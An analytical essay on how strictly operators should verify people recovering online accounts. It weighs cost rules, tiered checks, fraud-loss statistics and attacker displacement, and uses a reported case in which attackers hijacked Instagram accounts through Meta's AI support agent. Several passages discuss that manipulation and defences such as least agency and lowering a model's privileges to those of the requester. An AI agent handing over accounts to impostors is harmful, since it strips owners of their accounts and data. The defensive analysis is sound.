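This arithmetic justifies using tiers. Applying the $3 check to a million ordinary requests would cost about $3 million and prevent $360,000 in losses. That $3 million would pay for about 60,000 reviews of high-stakes requests.

NIST's assurance levels and the Australian-led guidance on agents both scale checks to possible harm. A security textbook by Pfleeger and Pfleeger likewise has a "principle of adequate protection", under which computer systems "must be protected to a degree consistent with their value". Herley quotes this in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* and complains that it is too vague to help anyone decide which attacks to neglect. He proposes that if researchers can identify the groups that a targeted attack reliably exploits, members of those groups should invest in extra defence. If nobody can identify them, he finds it hard to justify the spending.

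Short usernames pass that test, since anyone can recognise one. But Herley's article also shows how easily an operator can put an asset in the wrong tier. He used social networking accounts as an example of low-value assets that only occasionally lead to gain. An operator that set its tiers on that basis and never revisited them would have left @hey in the lowest tier.

Herley's focus on attackers' earnings can also hide an owner's loss. He discusses Mat Honan, a *Wired* journalist whose attackers spent several hours taking over a Twitter account and an iTunes account and wiping several devices. Herley argues that anyone hoping to make money from this would have been disappointed. That may be true, but Honan still lost the data. An operator setting tiers needs to know which people are most at risk from attackers who don't want money, and Herley leaves that question open.

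### The case for one strict check

One argument for applying the same strict check to everyone is that small losses add up. Tech Times' *Meta AI Support Breach* (2026) describes 20,225 accounts as potentially compromised. If the owner of each had lost $200, the total would have been about $4 million, or eight times the value of the username in the example.

Herley partly agrees with them. He concludes that everyone needs to defend against scalable attacks, because these attacks reach everybody. Meta's agent had made account takeover scalable. According to Krebs on Security, even the weakest form of MFA on Instagram, a code sent by text message, would probably have blocked the attack.

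By the end of 2021, Google had applied a minimum standard to 150 million accounts by automatically switching on two-step verification, its name for MFA, and account theft reportedly fell by 50% (*Simple But Not Secure*, 2024). The 50% figure is second-hand and has no comparison group, so other defences may explain part of the fall. But a fall that large would be hard to achieve by protecting only a few prominent people. The new European payment rules take a similar approach to changes of contact details.

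Some security researchers have set a higher standard. Herley quotes the computer scientist Fred Schneider, who wrote that a secure system "must defend against all possible attacks", including unknown ones, and Butler Lampson, who remarked that "there's no resting place on the road to perfection". Herley replies that if these statements were literally true, any defence short of perfection would be worthless and nobody could choose between defences. He doubts that either researcher holds so strict a view.

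The practical objection to using one check for all accounts is that no single level suits every account. The $3 check wastes money on ordinary accounts, while the $0.10 check misses one impostor in ten, which for the username means an average loss of $2,500 per request.

An operator can try to make a strict check less burdensome for owners, but that may weaken it. Many websites stop asking for a second factor on a device the owner has marked as trusted. They recognise the device by a cookie, a small file stored in the browser. *Simple But Not Secure* points out that an attacker who obtains the cookie can pose as the trusted device and skip the second factor. The shortcut also helps fewer owners in account recovery, since many have lost the device the website would recognise.

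Supporters of tiered checks and supporters of a strict minimum for all disagree mainly over how much proof to require from the owner of an account that looks unimportant. Those who favor tiers can accept a light check on every account, and those who favor a strict minimum can accept extra checks for a head of state.

### The case for removing the power

Bruce Schneier, a security writer, thinks Meta gave its agent a job that no chatbot should have, because language-model chatbots "are not trustworthy enough for this application". He accepts that Meta probably blocked the trick the hackers used, but argues that there are many others and that nobody can block them as a class.

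Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, drew a narrower lesson: "Don't wire your support bot up to allow one-shot account takeovers!" This would still allow an agent to handle part of account recovery, as long as it can't complete it alone.

Some businesses seem to take a similar view about money. The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot* reports that customers of Agentforce, Salesforce's agent product, have been reluctant to let agents take financially significant actions. The analyst Rebecca Wettemann described a fear of the AI "running off in the middle of the night" and issuing refunds.

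OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, comes close to this position. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced its list for agents, which includes a principle of "least agency". Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* explains this as giving agents only the minimum autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. Under this principle, a support agent should be able to recover accounts only if it needs that power, and it may not need it, because a web form could send the same reset link.

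Under the cost rule, if removing the power stopped every illegitimate request, r would be 1 and the saving on the ordinary account would be $0.40 per request. Removal would be worthwhile only if the alternative cost owners no more than about 40 cents extra. A web form that takes as long as the chat easily meets that condition, but a ticketing system that takes weeks does not. The true saving is less than $0.40, because some impostors will try the form or call the help desk instead.

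Schneier's argument is more convincing when the model decides whom to believe than when a gate does. David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends relying more on safeguards such as gates than on keeping malicious text away from the model. He also repeats a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's.

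A locked-out stranger has almost no privileges, so under this rule a support agent could do only what any stranger can, such as have the system send a code to the address already on file. This removes the agent's dangerous power and keeps most of the convenience, at least for owners who can still read that mailbox.

### Who pays for errors

In the cost rule, V is mostly the owner's loss, but the operator chooses the check. An operator that bears only part of the loss may reject a check that would be worthwhile overall. For example, if the operator bears 15% of a $200 loss, the automatic check saves it about $0.05 per request but costs $0.10.

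The 15% is realistic for some payments, since European customers bear about 85% of the losses from credit-transfer fraud. Across all the payment types the EBA and ECB examined, customers bore about two thirds of the losses in 2024, or €2.5 billion of €3.8 billion. Total losses rose by 23%, faster than fraud itself. The two authorities take this as a sign that providers recovered less of the stolen money than the year before.

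The split of fraud losses between providers and customers varies widely by country. For card fraud, providers bore more than 80% of the losses in Ireland, while customers bore more than 70% in Slovakia, Slovenia, Hungary and Lithuania. For credit transfers, Austrian providers bore about 40%, far more than providers in most other countries. The EBA and ECB suggest several reasons, including differences in how countries interpret the law and in how easily customers can dispute a payment. If banks counted only their own losses, a bank in Ireland and a bank in Hungary could therefore reasonably choose different checks for the same card fraud.

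European payment law partly corrects this by making a provider liable for unauthorised payments if it chose to skip strong authentication. Providers rarely use the low-risk exemption for credit transfers, and the EBA and ECB think this may be out of caution.

But the same approach can give companies a reason to add checks that do little for customers. The EBA and ECB suggest that customers may bear so much of the loss on credit transfers because some countries treat every payment that passed strong authentication as authorised by the customer. A check can then protect the provider from liability even when a fraudster has talked the customer through it. An operator that blamed the owner whenever an impostor passed its identity check would have the same incentive.

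The operator may not bear all of c either. If a check takes ten minutes of an owner's time, the operator loses nothing unless the owner leaves for a competitor, but it has to pay human reviewers. It may therefore impose too many tedious automatic checks and employ too few staff to help people who fail them.

Some losses fall on people who have no relationship with the operator. A thief can use a stolen Instagram account to defraud the owner's friends, who then lose money through their own banks. *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that UK Finance, the banks' trade body, wants stronger obligations on technology and telecommunications companies because criminals use those companies' services to manipulate victims. Banks would benefit from sharing the losses, but a platform that pays nothing when its accounts are used for fraud has less reason to protect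 them.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) predicts that the problem will grow, with a surge of attacks on organisations that lag in security and much of the harm falling on consumers and society. It also criticises earlier models of attack and defence for comparing what each side could gain without considering how likely companies are to invest. A support agent's operator could know which check is worthwhile and still not pay for it.

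### Where attackers go next

The cost rule treats p as fixed, but attackers respond to checks. Criminologists use the term displacement for crime that moves in response to a measure against it. *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* (2019) lists the forms displacement can take, including changes of place, time, method, target or type of crime. If an operator protects only valuable accounts, thieves may turn to ordinary ones or look for another way into the valuable ones.

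In the example, the $3 check becomes worthwhile on ordinary accounts if p rises above 1.6%, about eight times its original level. An operator that introduces tiers should therefore keep measuring attacks on the bottom tier, because p may not stay at 0.2%.

Payments provide some evidence of displacement, though it is weaker than it first appears. New types of fraud often target payments exempt from strong authentication or trick customers into authenticating a fraudulent payment, according to Banque de France's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025). The full report is more cautious, and bases the suggestion on the fact that most exempt online card payments had higher fraud rates than the 0.033% average for all card payments.

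That average includes payments in shops, which have very little fraud. A fairer comparison is the 0.091% average for online card payments. In the second half of 2024, the rate was 0.11% for small exempt payments, 0.13% for recurring payments and 0.02% for payments to trusted payees. Some types of exempt payment had somewhat more fraud than the average online card payment, and others had less.

Even a much higher fraud rate on unprotected payments would not prove that criminals had shifted to them. If criminals attacked all payments equally, more attacks would still succeed where there was no check. To show a shift, researchers would need to see attacks on unprotected payments rise after other payments became better protected.

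In Britain, losses from unauthorised fraud fell by 2% to £343.5 million in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, and the number of cases fell by 17%, Business Quarter reports. Losses from authorised push payment fraud, in which the criminal persuades the owner to send the money, rose by 22% to £316 million. Criminals switching from one method to the other can't explain most of this rise, because it was about £57 million and unauthorised losses fell by only about £7 million. Persuasion may have become easier or more profitable.

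Displacement is also rarely complete, and its extent depends on what the attackers want. A thief who wants to steal @hey and sell it gains little from a dormant account full of old photographs, but a criminal who can send scams from any account can switch much more easily.

Success can also make a check look unnecessary. Suppose the automatic check discourages so many impostors that p on ordinary accounts falls from 0.2% to 0.03%. The check would then save only about 5 cents per request, so following the rule would mean removing it, and the impostors might come back. *Security* (2018), a paper on when to retire old defences, warns that an attack may have become rare only because the defence made it unprofitable. The p in the rule should therefore be an estimate of how many impostors would come without the check, which is harder to measure.

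The paper also considers applying a defence to only a sample of cases, which weakens security somewhat but keeps some deterrence. An operator could give the $3 check to one ordinary request in 20. This wouldn't pay for itself through the impostors it caught, because the saving falls in the same proportion as the cost. It might still be worthwhile for deterring impostors and detecting a rise in p.

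Herley suggests another way to discourage attackers: creating phantom targets that look profitable but contain nothing. A social network could set up a few accounts with short, attractive names and no owners. Any request to recover one would be illegitimate, so the operator could study impostors' methods without inconveniencing real owners.

### Harm that has no price

The rule requires V in dollars, and there is no sensible price for the arrest of a dissident whose messages a government has read. But an operator's decisions still imply one. If 1% of requests about such an account are illegitimate and a $50 review would stop 90% of them, the review is worthwhile when V is above about $5,500. An operator that knows about the risk and declines to pay for the review in effect values the harm at less than that.

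More often the operator doesn't know that an account holder is at serious risk, because the account looks ordinary. This is the best argument for a high minimum, but its strength depends on figures nobody has. Suppose one ordinary-looking account in 10,000 belongs to someone at serious risk, and the operator values the harm at $5 million. If attackers were no more interested in these accounts than in others, the average V would rise from $200 to about $700 and the saving per request to $1.26, so applying the $3 check to everyone would still not be worthwhile.

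But a government may well be looking for these people. If 5% of requests about their accounts are illegitimate, checking those accounts alone adds 0.0001 × 0.05 × 0.9 × $5 million = $22.50 to the average saving per request. The $3 check is then easily worthwhile on every account, even if it stops only half of such determined attackers, so a few hidden high-stakes accounts can outweigh all the others and reverse the answer.

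This conclusion raises a question of fairness, since nearly 10,000 people would have to accept a stricter check to protect one. Three dollars' worth of inconvenience is a small sacrifice if it may keep someone else out of prison. Protection programmes reduce the need for a stricter check on everyone, but people who have never heard of them still depend on the minimum check.

Tiers can be unfair in the opposite way. A tier based on resale value gives the best protection to owners of expensive assets, and a company's own list can favour business partners, as Meta's cross-check lists did. Setting V by the harm the owner could suffer is fairer than setting it by market price, though an operator usually knows much less about that harm.

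### Owners who fail the check

The largest part of c may be the harm to owners whom the check wrongly turns away. If a check permanently locks out a share f of legitimate requesters, and each loses L, it adds f × L to the average cost. Suppose a lockout is as bad for the owner as a takeover, so that L equals V. Ignoring the check's other costs, the rule becomes

p·r·V > (1 − p)·f·V

V appears on both sides and cancels, leaving

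f < p·r / (1 − p)

The check must lock out fewer than about 1 owner in 550 for the ordinary account, but it can lock out almost 1 in 20 for the username. The limit is looser for the username only because requests about it are more often illegitimate. The username's higher value doesn't change the limit, because a lockout also harms its owner more.

High stakes justify a strict check mainly when misuse would be much worse than a lockout. Keeping a head of state from posting for two days does little harm compared with the damage a false announcement could do. For the owner of a dormant account, though, a lockout could be as bad as a theft or worse, because the owner could lose photographs that a thief might not have deleted.

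In Google's study, 38% of users did not have their phone when challenged. A check that depends on one device would therefore easily exceed the limit for ordinary accounts if every failure were final. People who share a phone, change numbers often or can't afford a second device probably fail more often than the average owner and have fewer alternatives. An operator that looks only at the average failure rate could miss this, so it should also measure failures separately for groups such as people on prepaid phones.

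A failed check can lead to a delay instead of a refusal. If the owner of the dormant account can't receive a code, the system could write to the old email address and wait two weeks for an objection before asking for other proof. That wait is tolerable for someone who hasn't logged in for years but far too long for a small business that takes orders through its account, so the operator would have to offer the business owner a quicker route, such as an appointment with staff.
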